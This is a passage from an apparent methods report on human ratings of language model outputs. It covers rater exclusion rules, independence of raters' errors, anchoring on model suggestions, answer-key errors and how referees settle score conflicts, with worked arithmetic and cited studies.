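Discarding the score furthest from the other two is worse here than discarding one at random, because two scores are often close together by luck and both wrong. The rule makes more sense if very large errors are common, but taking the median is safer in that case.

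The common rule of removing scores more than two standard deviations from the mean removes no scores in small panels. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, so with three raters no score can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean, and with five none can be more than 1.79. Examiner A's 1 for the contested Thai answer is only 1.14 standard deviations below the panel's mean.

ITU's more careful version of this kind of rule removes a viewer only if more than 5% of that person's scores are outliers and these fall above and below the mean in fairly similar numbers. It would remove a viewer with six very high and four very low scores in 100, but keep one with ten very low scores. The rule therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps consistently severe ones, whose severity the team can correct. ITU restricts it to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people, and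 allows it to be applied only once per experiment. Removing someone shrinks the spread of scores, so a second round could turn ordinary viewers into outliers.

Another ITU rule correlates each viewer's scores with the panel's averages. It removes anyone whose correlation is more than one standard deviation below the typical viewer's, unless the correlation exceeds a fixed level of 0.85 or 0.70, depending on the test method. If correlations are normally distributed, about one person in six falls below the first threshold even when all are equally careful. Raters of long answers rarely agree well enough to reach the fixed level, so this rule would probably remove about three people from a panel of 20 without good reason. ITU also offers a method that keeps everyone but gives erratic viewers less weight. A viewer whose scores scatter twice as widely as another's gets a quarter of the weight.

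### When the outlier is a minority

Agreement-based rules are most harmful when people really hold different views. In the earlier example, a fifth of people consider each of chatbot A's answers unsafe. If two of its ten raters call everything unsafe and the other eight call everything safe, 29 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, or 64%. Removing the two raters who agree least with the rest raises agreement to 100% but lowers the share of "unsafe" ratings from 20% to zero.

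Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well such rules distinguish dissenters from "spammers", people who answer without trying. In the two datasets they used, other checks had already identified the spammers, who made up 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller part of DICES and 40 of the 207 workers in a survey about crowd work. They ranked people by average kappa with the others and by two methods designed for crowd labels, then removed the lowest-ranked.

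On DICES, two of the three methods separated spammers from honest raters slightly better than removing nobody did, and they did best when they removed only 2 to 4% of raters. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once removals passed about 5%, every method moved the average answers further from those of the honest raters. Spammers made up 15 to 19% of each dataset, so the methods failed well before they could have removed them all.

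Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Agreement with other raters is a poor way to detect this. If 70% of people would call each answer safe, two honest raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with an honest rater 70% of the time, so a rule that discards raters for low agreement would discard the honest ones first.

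This evidence comes from only two datasets, and the original checks may have mislabeled some people as spammers. But the problem follows from the arithmetic, so it should arise wherever raters disagree and one answer is popular. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other signals as well, such as timing and test questions with clear answers.

*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates each group's views separately, so that a group's shared dissent does not count as spam. In simulations, its estimates of minority opinion became less accurate as spam increased, and smaller groups needed more ratings per item. The method can only help if the team knows which groups matter and has recruited enough people from each.

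### How often researchers discard ratings

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labeled or written the texts, and in another 16 people had only checked automatically created data. The 298 papers reported these practices:

| Practice | Papers | Share |
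|---|---|---|
| Measured agreement | 156 | 52% |
| Filtered the data | 46 | 15% |
| Removed annotators | 39 | 13% |
| Used control questions with known answers | 28 | 9% |

Of the 46 papers that filtered data, 29 did so by agreement, 16 after manual inspection and 11 by time, with some using more than one method. Agreement, the most common criterion, is also the most likely to inflate results, because filtering by it usually removes whole items on which annotators disagree. In an evaluation of language models, this would leave the easy cases and make both the raters and the systems look better.

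About half of the papers that reported an agreement figure did not interpret it, and none gave a confidence interval. When researchers measured agreement on only part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items. The survey's list of quality measures does not include warm-up periods.

The survey's first author was its only annotator and checked the labels repeatedly. The survey could count only what papers mention, so it probably missed some exclusions. But the papers came from leading conferences, where quality control may be better than average. Klie and colleagues warn that filtering can make data less diverse and prefer improving the instructions where possible.

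### Keeping exclusions from deciding the result

A team should fix its exclusion rules before it sees any scores. If it can use or skip each of four rules, it has 16 possible versions of the data. When two systems are about equally good, some versions may favor one and some the other, and a team that chooses after seeing the scores can find a reason for the version it likes. The team should specify exact thresholds in advance, and whether failing a check removes one rating, one session or all of that person's ratings.

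*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) registered its exclusion rules in advance. The researchers excluded people who failed attention or bot checks, took longer than 48 minutes or submitted duplicate responses, which left 165 people. They then repeated the main analyses under stricter rules, the strictest of which left 156. The stricter rules hardly changed the results. The slope linking disagreement among people to disagreement among language models was 0.339 in the main sample and 0.343 without those who gave the same answer throughout.

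Exclusions should also not depend on which system benefits. A rule can favor one system unintentionally. For example, a minimum of 60 seconds per answer would remove more ratings of a system that writes briefly, because short answers take less time to read. A minimum that increases with the length of the text avoids this. When a rater has scored both systems' answers to a prompt, the team should discard both scores or neither. Someone who cannot see the systems' names should make any decision that requires judgment, and the team should count how many ratings were discarded for each system.

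Results should appear with and without the exclusions, as ITU requires for its original and adjusted means, and the whole analysis has to be rerun without the excluded ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tested the effect of removing raters whose scores fitted its Rasch model poorly. The correlation between human and model estimates of the summaries' quality stayed at 0.372, but it could not have changed, because the researchers reused the quality estimates from the original fit, which included the removed raters. They did recalculate the correlation for how hard each summary was to judge, and it fell from 0.283 to 0.222.

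If leaving out a few raters changes the winner, the evaluation has not established which system is better. Collecting ratings from other people is then more useful than arguing about the exclusion rule. Klie and colleagues likewise recommend having someone else redo a removed annotator's work, and paying the removed annotator for the original work unless there is compelling evidence of fraud.

Teams should keep the ratings they exclude so that others can test the exclusion rule. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and found only two that had enough ratings per item and still included the responses of known spammers.

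## Keeping ratings independent of one another

Discarding careless ratings helps little if the remaining raters all make the same mistakes. Two raters are independent if, once we know an item's true score, knowing one rater's error doesn't help us predict the other's. Suppose an item's true score is 6 and the first rater gives it 8. If we would then raise our guess of the second rater's score from 6 to 7, their errors are not independent. Independent raters' scores still rise and fall together across items, because both raters give good answers higher scores.

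Raters can work alone without being independent. Two people who have never met will make the same errors if they mark against the same faulty answer key. Two raters who share an office can still be independent if neither knows the other's scores and they haven't picked up the same habits. Independence matters because even a weak correlation between raters' errors limits how accurate a panel of any size can be.

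### Seeing other people's scores

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times in a row. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing about the others' answers. Each group answered two questions under each condition. The students were paid for accuracy in every round, so nobody gained by conforming.

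When the students saw others' answers, their own became much less spread out, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. An observer also had to count outward from the middle of the group's answers by about one more answer on each side to enclose the true value. The students nevertheless became more confident.

An identity explains how the spread can shrink without any gain for the group:

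average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance around their mean

Suppose an item deserves a 5 and three raters give it 3, 6 and 9. They then see the mean and each move halfway toward it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 6, 9 | 4.5, 6, 7.5 |
| Average squared error of the raters | 7 | 2.5 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance around the mean | 6 | 1.5 |
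| Typical error of the mean, estimated from the spread | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The individual raters have improved, but the mean is still 6. A team that saw only the second set of ratings would think the mean was twice as precise as it is.

Farrell reanalyzed the Zurich data later in 2011 and objected that the students' individual estimates had improved. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) agreed, but said the identity implies this improvement whenever the spread falls and the group's error stays the same. They were concerned about someone who consults several experts and takes their agreement as evidence, which is the right concern for an evaluation that averages ratings.

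### How general the harm is

Later experiments show that seeing others' answers can also make the average better. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment in which 1,360 people, in groups of 40, estimated things like the number of candies in a jar. Everyone answered once alone and then revised twice. In some groups, everyone had the same number of neighbors and saw those neighbors' average answer. In these groups, the spread of answers fell by 43%, individual error by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. In control groups, where people revised without seeing anyone else's answers, the mean did not improve significantly. Becker calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the expected size.

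The mean improved because people who were more accurate at first changed their answers less, which gave them more influence. In other groups, far more people could see one randomly chosen person's answer than anyone else's. The mean did not reliably improve in these groups. Its error fell by 43% when that person's answer pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

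Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the Zurich one, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Concentrating influence in a few people tended to make groups more accurate when the first answers had a long tail of extreme guesses, and less accurate when they were closer to a bell curve. A score from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as a guess at a number of murders can, so this benefit of influence is less likely to carry over to ratings.

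Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, found a more consistent benefit for individuals. In six experiments with 2,236 trials, people were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, even when their group's average got worse. Pilgrim and Becker describe the group's accuracy as fragile.

It also matters whether the people who hold firm are right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which people influenced each other substantially even though they were anonymous and the questions were purely logical. The group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to be confident but wrong. Rating a fluent proof with a hidden flaw raises the same problem, because the raters who missed the flaw may be the most confident, and those who noticed something odd may give way to them.

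Sharing scores does not always harm the average, but an evaluation team has little reason to risk it. The team cannot know in advance whether its most stubborn raters are its best, and after sharing, the spread of the ratings no longer shows how precise the average is. The rating software should hide all other scores, including running averages, until a rater has submitted their own. Running averages may be the most harmful to show. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports an experiment in which people followed others substantially more when they saw an average than when they saw a list of separate estimates.

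### Talking before scoring

Discussion adds arguments and personalities to the exchange of scores. Suppose that three raters have independent errors with a variance of E. Before anyone writes down a score, the most talkative one announces an opinion, and the other two each move halfway toward it. The talkative rater's error now makes up two thirds of the panel's average, and each of the others' errors makes up one sixth. The error variance of the average is

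E × (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = E/2

The panel of three is only as accurate as two independent raters. The three scores are also half as far apart as before, so a team that calculated the error from their spread would get E/12, a sixth of the real value.

In simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging separate estimates did better than discussion when the group's members were similarly skilled. With a mixture of good and bad performers, discussion did better in the long run because members eventually learned whom to follow. Discussion is probably less useful for raters of language model outputs, because they seldom learn who was right and a qualifying test should already have removed the weakest.

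A team can keep ratings independent by having everyone submit a score before any discussion. Raters can still discuss the item afterward, as long as the team keeps the original scores.

### System names and the order of items

Raters who know which system wrote an answer may let its reputation influence their scores. If they all expect the newer model to be better, they will all tend to score its answers too high. In the earlier example with 600 shared prompts, the difference between two systems had a standard error of 0.086 points. If the raters added 0.3 points for a famous name, the favored system would lead by about three and a half standard errors even if the two systems were equally good.

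The team should therefore hide the systems' names and anything in an answer that reveals them, such as a sentence in which the model introduces itself. It should also relabel the systems for each prompt, because a rater who has seen 20 good answers from "Model A" will expect the next one to be good too. The Thai examiners did not know that any model had taken part, which is a stronger form of blinding.

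Some systems have a style that raters can recognize even when the systems' names are hidden. To check for this, the team can ask raters at the end to guess which system wrote each of several answers. With two systems and 200 guesses in total, raters guessing at random would rarely get more than 57% right. A higher share suggests that the blinding failed, although raters may also guess well by assuming that the better answer comes from the better-known model.

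Raters' errors can also be correlated when everyone sees the items in the same order. An average answer looks better right after a terrible one, so if everyone sees the terrible answer first, everyone overrates the next. Suppose these effects contribute 0.5 of a total error variance of 3. With a shared order, errors correlate at 0.5/3, or 0.17, and averaging five raters reduces error only as much as averaging three independent ones. If each rater gets a separate random order, the effects are just as large but fall on different items for different raters, so the five raters again count as five independent ones. Shuffling the items once and giving everyone the same shuffled list does not help. Lorenz and colleagues took a similar precaution by varying the order of questions and conditions between sessions.

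### Seeing a model's grade first

Teams sometimes show raters a grade from a language model and ask them to correct it. Raters then tend to stay close to that grade, which psychologists call anchoring. If all the raters see the same grade, they all move toward the same errors.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labeled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, mostly about health and vaccination. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as choices already highlighted on the screen.

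| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the people's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's suggestions made annotators more confident but did not save them any time. They also changed what the annotations seemed to show about the community. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw the suggestions as text found 19.

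Some of the increase could come from good suggestions that people would otherwise have missed. But the researchers repeated the test with another model, Llama 3.1, and its F1 score also reached 0.79, up from 0.44, when the annotators had seen its suggestions. The two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, so each group of annotators had moved toward the labels of the model whose suggestions it saw. If people had adopted suggestions only because they were right, both groups should have moved toward the same labels.

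These annotators were crowd workers, but experts also anchor on suggestions they see. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators chose the same labels as a model 43.9% of the time without seeing its suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw them.

Anchoring is most damaging when human ratings are used to check a model grader, because the grader has influenced the scores meant to test it. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that some teams feed the corrected grades back to the grader as examples, which passes the bias on.

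Having people score first removes the anchor. The essay objects that this leaves them without support in a difficult task, since a long answer is hard to sum up in one number. It proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs and that a model search the answers for that information. This could make the work easier, but the raters would then share any mistakes the model makes. A team that tries it should have people search a random sample of the answers themselves, without seeing what the model found.

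### Raters who use the same chatbot

A rater can also use a language model's opinion without telling anyone. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts.

Crowd workers' use of language models remains a problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

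All these figures are for writing tasks, and the share for rating tasks could be quite different. Choosing a number takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but a rater could still use a chatbot to avoid reading a long answer carefully.

If three of ten raters paste each item into the same chatbot and copy its score, the panel has eight separate opinions, one of which counts three times. If the chatbot's errors are as large as a person's, the error variance of the average is (7 + 3²)/100 = 0.16 times that of a single rating, so the average is about as accurate as one of six independent ratings. Using different chatbots would probably not help much, since Kohli found that nine language models were equivalent to only two or three independent votes.

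Copied scores are harder to detect than copied text. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 14 mentioned answers that were very similar across workers. These signs help less with scores, because a single number has no style and honest raters often give the same one. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) considers peer prediction, which scores workers by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers. This can catch people who simply copy, but catching those who cheat more cleverly may require checking many answers against the truth.

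Shared errors are better evidence than shared scores that ratings aren't independent, because two careful people will often agree on a correct score but have little reason to make the same unusual mistake repeatedly. To check whether raters are relying on a chatbot, a team can run several popular chatbots on its known-answer items and look for raters who repeat one chatbot's mistakes.

Precautions against workers using language models may also fail. Among the surveyed researchers who had taken precautions, about two thirds warned workers not to use models and a third disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give some workers the idea of using a model. Supervised raters are safer for high-stakes evaluations.

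### Errors in the answer key

Anything the raters receive can contain a mistake, including the prompt, the instructions and the answer key. If the key is wrong, every rater who follows it makes the same error. This is worse than ordinary correlated error because the mistake becomes part of the true score, so we can detect it only by comparing the key with the correct answer.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found such mistakes in a test of theoretical physics. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research problems with solutions, and the researchers compared AI agents' final answers with a key. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle mistakes. After the specialists corrected them, all of the model's answers to these problems were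 right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Chandra and colleagues did not use a panel of raters, and a panel would not have helped. Ten people comparing a correct answer with the same wrong number would all have marked the answer wrong.

The key can also be too narrow. Two of the prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers widened the key to accept the agents' choices. Other physics tests have had similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading benchmarks, which revealed broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum.

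Errors in an answer key lower the scores of strong systems most. Suppose 4 of 50 answers in a key are wrong. A perfect system scores 46 instead of 50, while a system that solves half the problems loses only about 2 points, because it would have failed half of those four anyway. As systems improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

A second specialist should solve each problem, or a random sample of the problems if solving all of them is too expensive, without seeing the first solution. When a strong system or several careful raters disagree with the answer key, someone should check the key before marking the answer wrong. The team should apply every correction to all the systems. It should also search for errors among all the systems' failures, because searching only one system's failures would give that system more chances to regain points.

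### How to detect dependence

Shared errors raise agreement, so the team has to compare raters who shared a condition, such as a trainer or item order, with raters who did not.

Suppose that a team randomly assigns raters to one of two trainers and that everyone then scores the same items. In the earlier example, true scores have a variance of 2 and errors a variance of 3. If the errors of raters with the same trainer correlate at 0.2, and those of raters with different trainers are unrelated, the scores will correlate as follows:

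same trainer: (2 + 0.2 × 3) / 5 = 0.52

different trainers: 2 / 5 = 0.40

The gap of 0.12 measures the shared error. Dividing it by 1 − 0.40, the share of the variance that comes from errors, gives the correlation of 0.2. With 200 items and only one pair of each kind, the gap has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be chance, and the team needs several raters in each group. It also needs to assign raters to the groups at random, because otherwise the groups might differ for other reasons, such as where the raters came from.

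Another test is whether larger panels improve as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. This requires items whose correct scores the team knows from outside the panel. The team averages the scores of random groups of 1, 2, 5 and 10 raters and calculates the squared correlation of each average with the correct scores. In the example, the results would be:

| Raters averaged | Spearman–Brown prediction | If errors correlate at 0.2 |
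|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The prediction has to start from the squared correlation between single ratings and the correct scores, which is 0.40 here. Shared errors inflate the raters' agreement with each other, so that agreement can't be used instead.

A shortfall shows that errors are related but not why. The raters may have copied each other, or some items may mislead most people. Comparing raters under different conditions can help separate these causes. Neither test can reveal a mistake that is also in the scores used for comparison.

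## Reviewers and referees: checking ratings and settling conflicts

Independent raters sometimes give the same output very different scores, and someone then has to decide the final score. Many evaluations also have someone check the raters' work. Both jobs give one person influence over many ratings, so organizing them badly can make the raters' errors correlated again.

### Separate roles

An evaluation with human raters has four jobs to fill, and each needs different information:

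| Role | Task | May see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Assigns items and keeps the key that links each output to its system | Everything | – |
| Rater | Scores items | The item, the instructions and the scored examples | System names and other people's scores |
| Reviewer | Checks raters' work and the instructions | Submitted scores, reasons and completion times | System names |
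| Referee | Settles the score when raters conflict | The item and instructions at first, and the raters' scores and reasons after recording a score of their own | System names and raters' names |

A small team may have to give one person two of these jobs. The organizer and the referee should at least be different people, because a referee who knows which system wrote an answer can favor that system without meaning to.

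Researchers use the terms "reviewer" and "referee" inconsistently. *MetaRigor* (2026), which evaluates AI-written meta-analyses, calls its raters "reviewers", and the mathematics benchmark First Proof calls its raters "referees".

A reviewer can return work when a rater has skipped a criterion or written a reason that contradicts the score. The reviewer should not suggest a score, because one reviewer may check everyone's work, and that reviewer's preference for long answers could then affect every rating in the study instead of just one rater's. When a rater asks what an instruction means, the reviewer should send the answer to all the raters.

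The choice of reviewers also affects which mistakes get caught. In *RAVEL* (2026), two experts scored each machine-written text. The five experts who had agreed most with the others then rechecked all the annotations in the data that the researchers planned to publish. Reviewers chosen this way are good at spotting careless mistakes, but they are the least likely to notice a mistake that most raters make. Choosing reviewers by their results on items with known answers would avoid this.

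The rating software should lock each score on submission and store any later change as a separate entry. After a referee or a discussion settles an item, all its final scores are the same, so only the first scores can show how noisy the raters were or how severe each one was. Keeping them also lets others apply a different rule for settling conflicts and see whether the results change.

### Two scores and a referee

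Essay examinations provide the usual model. Two examiners mark each essay without seeing each other's marks. If the marks are close, their average or sum becomes the final score. If they are far apart, a third examiner, often a more senior one, marks the essay.

*MetaRigor* uses much the same method. Two people scored each manuscript from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, and the average of their two scores was the initial score for each criterion. Before the formal evaluation, the researchers decided how large a disagreement would require adjudication and set the rules for adjudicating it.

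The threshold determines how much work the referee gets. Assuming normally distributed errors and, as in the earlier example, an error variance of 3 for a single rating, two independent ratings differ by at least two points on 41% of items, by at least three on 22% and by at least four on 10%. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the scores could pick one that gives a favored system a second chance.

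The team also has to decide how to count the referee's score. Suppose two raters score an answer 3 and 6, and the referee, who has not seen those scores, gives it 5. The table shows the final score under each of five rules. The last column gives the error variance for items whose first two scores are three points apart, assuming the referee is as noisy as the raters.

| Rule | Final score | Error variance |
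|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first two, with no referee | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of all three | 4.67 | 1.0 |
| Median of all three | 5 | 1.4 |
| Mean of the closest pair | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Referee's score alone | 5 | 3.0 |

Using only the referee's score and using only the closest pair of scores are both worse than not calling a referee at all. The first rule discards two ratings. The second discards one, and which one depends on where the referee's score happens to fall. It also needs a tie-break for scores such as 2, 4 and 3, where two pairs are equally close.

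Using the referee's score alone is more accurate than averaging all three scores when the referee's error variance is less than a quarter of a rater's, which means a typical error less than half as large. A specialist checking a calculation could easily be that much better than the raters, but a senior colleague judging whether an essay reads well probably isn't.

The average of two scores can be accurate even when the scores are far apart. If one rater scores an item 1.5 points too high and the other scores it 1.5 points too low, the scores differ by three points but their average is exactly right. If both raters score it two points too high, they agree but the average is two points too high. When errors are normally distributed with the same variance for both raters, the size of the gap gives no information about the error of the average. In that case, a third rating improves the average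 for a disputed item no more than for any other item.

Gaps between ratings are more informative when they come from slips, such as a misread question or a score typed in the wrong box. Disputed items are worth checking for these slips and for omissions in the instructions, such as the rule on missing citations that the Thai examiners lacked.

If a quarter of items go to a referee, each item takes 2.25 ratings on average, so 1,000 items take 2,250 ratings, compared with 3,000 if every item gets a third rating. The saving is smaller when referees are expensive. If a referee's time costs three times as much as a rater's, each item costs as much as 2.75 ordinary ratings on average. A team that only wants to compare two systems' averages would usually do better to spend the extra money on new items. Referees are more useful when individual scores matter, as they do in an answer key.

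### Wrong scores that nobody checks

Sending only conflicts to a referee leaves a blind spot, since nobody checks two raters who agree on a wrong score.

Suppose two raters each give the right yes/no label 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of items and are both wrong on 4%. If their errors correlate at 0.2, they disagree on only 25.6% but are both wrong on 7.2%. The raters look more reliable and the referee has fewer items to settle, but nearly twice as many errors go undetected. In this second case, a referee who is right 90% of the time would get another 2.6% of all items wrong, so about three quarters of the remaining errors would be on items the referee never saw.

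The organizer can fix this by also sending the referee a random sample of the items the raters agreed on. These should be mixed with the disputed items, because a referee who knows that two people have already agreed is likely to go along with them. Sending the referee one in ten of the agreed items raises the average number of ratings per item from 2.25 to about 2.33.

If the error rate among agreed items is about 10%, an audit of 100 of them estimates it with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the referee finds no errors in the 100, the true rate is probably below 3%. Referees make mistakes too, so the team should check why the referee and the raters differed on an item before counting it as the raters' error. If the referee finds many real errors, the team has to find out what they have in common and recheck every item of that kind, as well as correcting the sampled items.

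Conflicts between raters cannot appear on items that have only one rating. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a collection of 435 machine-written proofs of competition problems. After a calibration phase to align their standards, five people with experience in national olympiads or at the level of the Putnam, a North American university contest, scored the proofs from 0 to 7. For 41% of the proofs, more than one person gave a score, and those scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled disagreements by discussion.

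By these figures, about 22 of the roughly 178 proofs with several scores had a gap of two points or more. If the other 257 proofs were similar, a second expert would have differed from the first by at least two points on about 32 of them. Without a second score, nobody could identify and discuss those cases. This matters because Ma and colleagues used the scores to test model graders. Their best grader differed from the experts by 0.93 points on average, and some of that difference must come from noise in the experts' own scores.

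The marking schemes were another possible source of error that the experts shared. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Two people who follow one of the weaker schemes could agree on the wrong score. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the experts to treat the scheme as a reference rather than a checklist, and to give credit for valid proofs that used a different approach.

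### Checking in both directions

A referee who rechecks only low scores can only raise them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A program first compared each answer with a reference text. A small language model, phi4-mini, then judged all the answers except those to yes/no questions.

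DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked last on the program's scores. It tied for first when phi4-mini could change the program's failures to passes but not its passes to failures, and ranked seventh when phi4-mini could change both. Both graders were automatic, but a human referee who saw only the failures would create the same bias. A team should therefore audit passes as well as failures, and sample both from every system.

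Pall then personally judged 238 items to check the graders. On 174 of them, phi4-mini had disagreed with another model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pall sided with Gemini on 57% of these and with phi4-mini on 43%. The disputed items included ten DeepSeek answers that the program had failed and phi4-mini had passed. Pall rejected seven of them. This sample is too small and selective to correct the model's ranking, but it gives good reason to distrust the tie for first place.

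The other 64 items were a control sample on which the scoring methods had not conflicted. Pall disagreed with the shared verdict on seven of them (11%), all of which would have been missed by a check limited to disputed items. The sample had eight items from each of eight categories, so 11% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

One person's verdicts may be idiosyncratic, especially when that person also wrote the questions, so two outside adjudicators rechecked 62 of the 174 disputed items. They did not know which model had written each answer or how the graders and the other adjudicator had judged it. They agreed with each other on 51 items (kappa 0.65). One agreed with Pall on 54 items and the other on 51. The two outsiders agreed least often, 62.5% of the time, on questions about the order and timing of rules.

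This is decent evidence that Pall's verdicts were not peculiar to Pall, but weaker evidence that they were right, because all three people could have misread the same regulation. The outsiders were acquaintances of Pall who had no role in building the benchmark, and Pall does not describe them as subject specialists. They also rechecked only disputed items, so nobody besides Pall examined the 64 control items. Rechecking some of those would have taken little extra work and would have tested the verdicts on which the scoring methods had agreed.

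### Discussion or averaging

When two raters disagree, a team can average their scores or ask them to talk until they agree. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two methods on ratings of language model outputs, so the choice depends on indirect evidence and on the kind of disagreement.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, has a clear procedure for discussion. Both authors scored all 4,134 responses on three qualities. A gap of two or more points on any of them led to these steps:

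1. Each rater rereads the notes on what a good response to this request must do.
2. The raters exchange their scores and written justifications.
3. They agree on a final score, which may be either original score or a new one, and write down why.

Smaller gaps do not lead to a discussion, but the procedure tracks them to check whether one rater regularly gives higher ratings. The written reasons are the best part of this design, because they let an outsider see whether an argument settled the conflict or one person gave way.

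Discussion has to work very well to beat averaging. The raters who gave 3 and 6 each have an error variance of 3. If they always adopt one of their two scores, they must choose the one nearer the true score about 88% of the time to match the accuracy of the average. If they choose at random, the error variance is 3.75, compared with 1.5 for the average. If they always choose the nearer score, it falls to 0.8, which is lower than the error variance of the mean of three ratings.

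Whether raters can choose well between their scores depends on the question. If one rater has found a wrong date or a counterexample, the other can check it and change their score for a good reason. If they disagree about how warm an answer sounds, they can't look up the answer, and the more confident person may win. In the experiments on social influence, too, much depended on whether the people who held firm were right. It therefore makes sense for raters to discuss disagreements about facts and to average their scores when they disagree about degree. *RAVEL* averaged its two scores for texts partly to preserve the diversity of people's judgments.

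Teams can also combine the methods. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics used separate links to rate responses to health misinformation. They and a domain expert then discussed the cases where their ratings differed most, and the researchers used the mean of the three ratings to test a model grader. In a good version of this method, each rater privately enters a second score after the discussion, and the team averages the second scores and compares them with the first. If most of the changes are toward one rater's score or the expert's opinion, the average reflects fewer independent opinions than there are raters.

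Voting is a poor way to settle a disagreement if the wrong parties get a vote. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two adjudicators recheck labels for hallucinations (statements a model has made up). Neither could see the other's decision at first, but both saw the original label and two language models' reasons for their verdicts. If the adjudicators still disagreed after a joint review, the final label came from a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. With only two possible labels, the adjudicators' opposing votes cancel, so the two models' votes decide the label whenever they agree, even though the study was about how well models do this task. A third person who had seen none of the earlier verdicts would have been a better tie-breaker.

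### First Proof's second batch

First Proof is a nonprofit project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

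In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten problems and recruited 30 mathematicians to grade the 39 solutions. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem. First Proof calls the mathematicians referees, but in this report's terms they were raters. The editors, who read the mathematicians' reports and decided on a single verdict for each solution, were the referees.

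Three experts were available for each problem, and two or three of them graded each solution, depending on how intricate it looked to the editors. The solutions carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system each name stood for. The experts met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own judgments. They gave the most weight to correctness and recommended one of four grades. The last column shows the editors' final verdicts:

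| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

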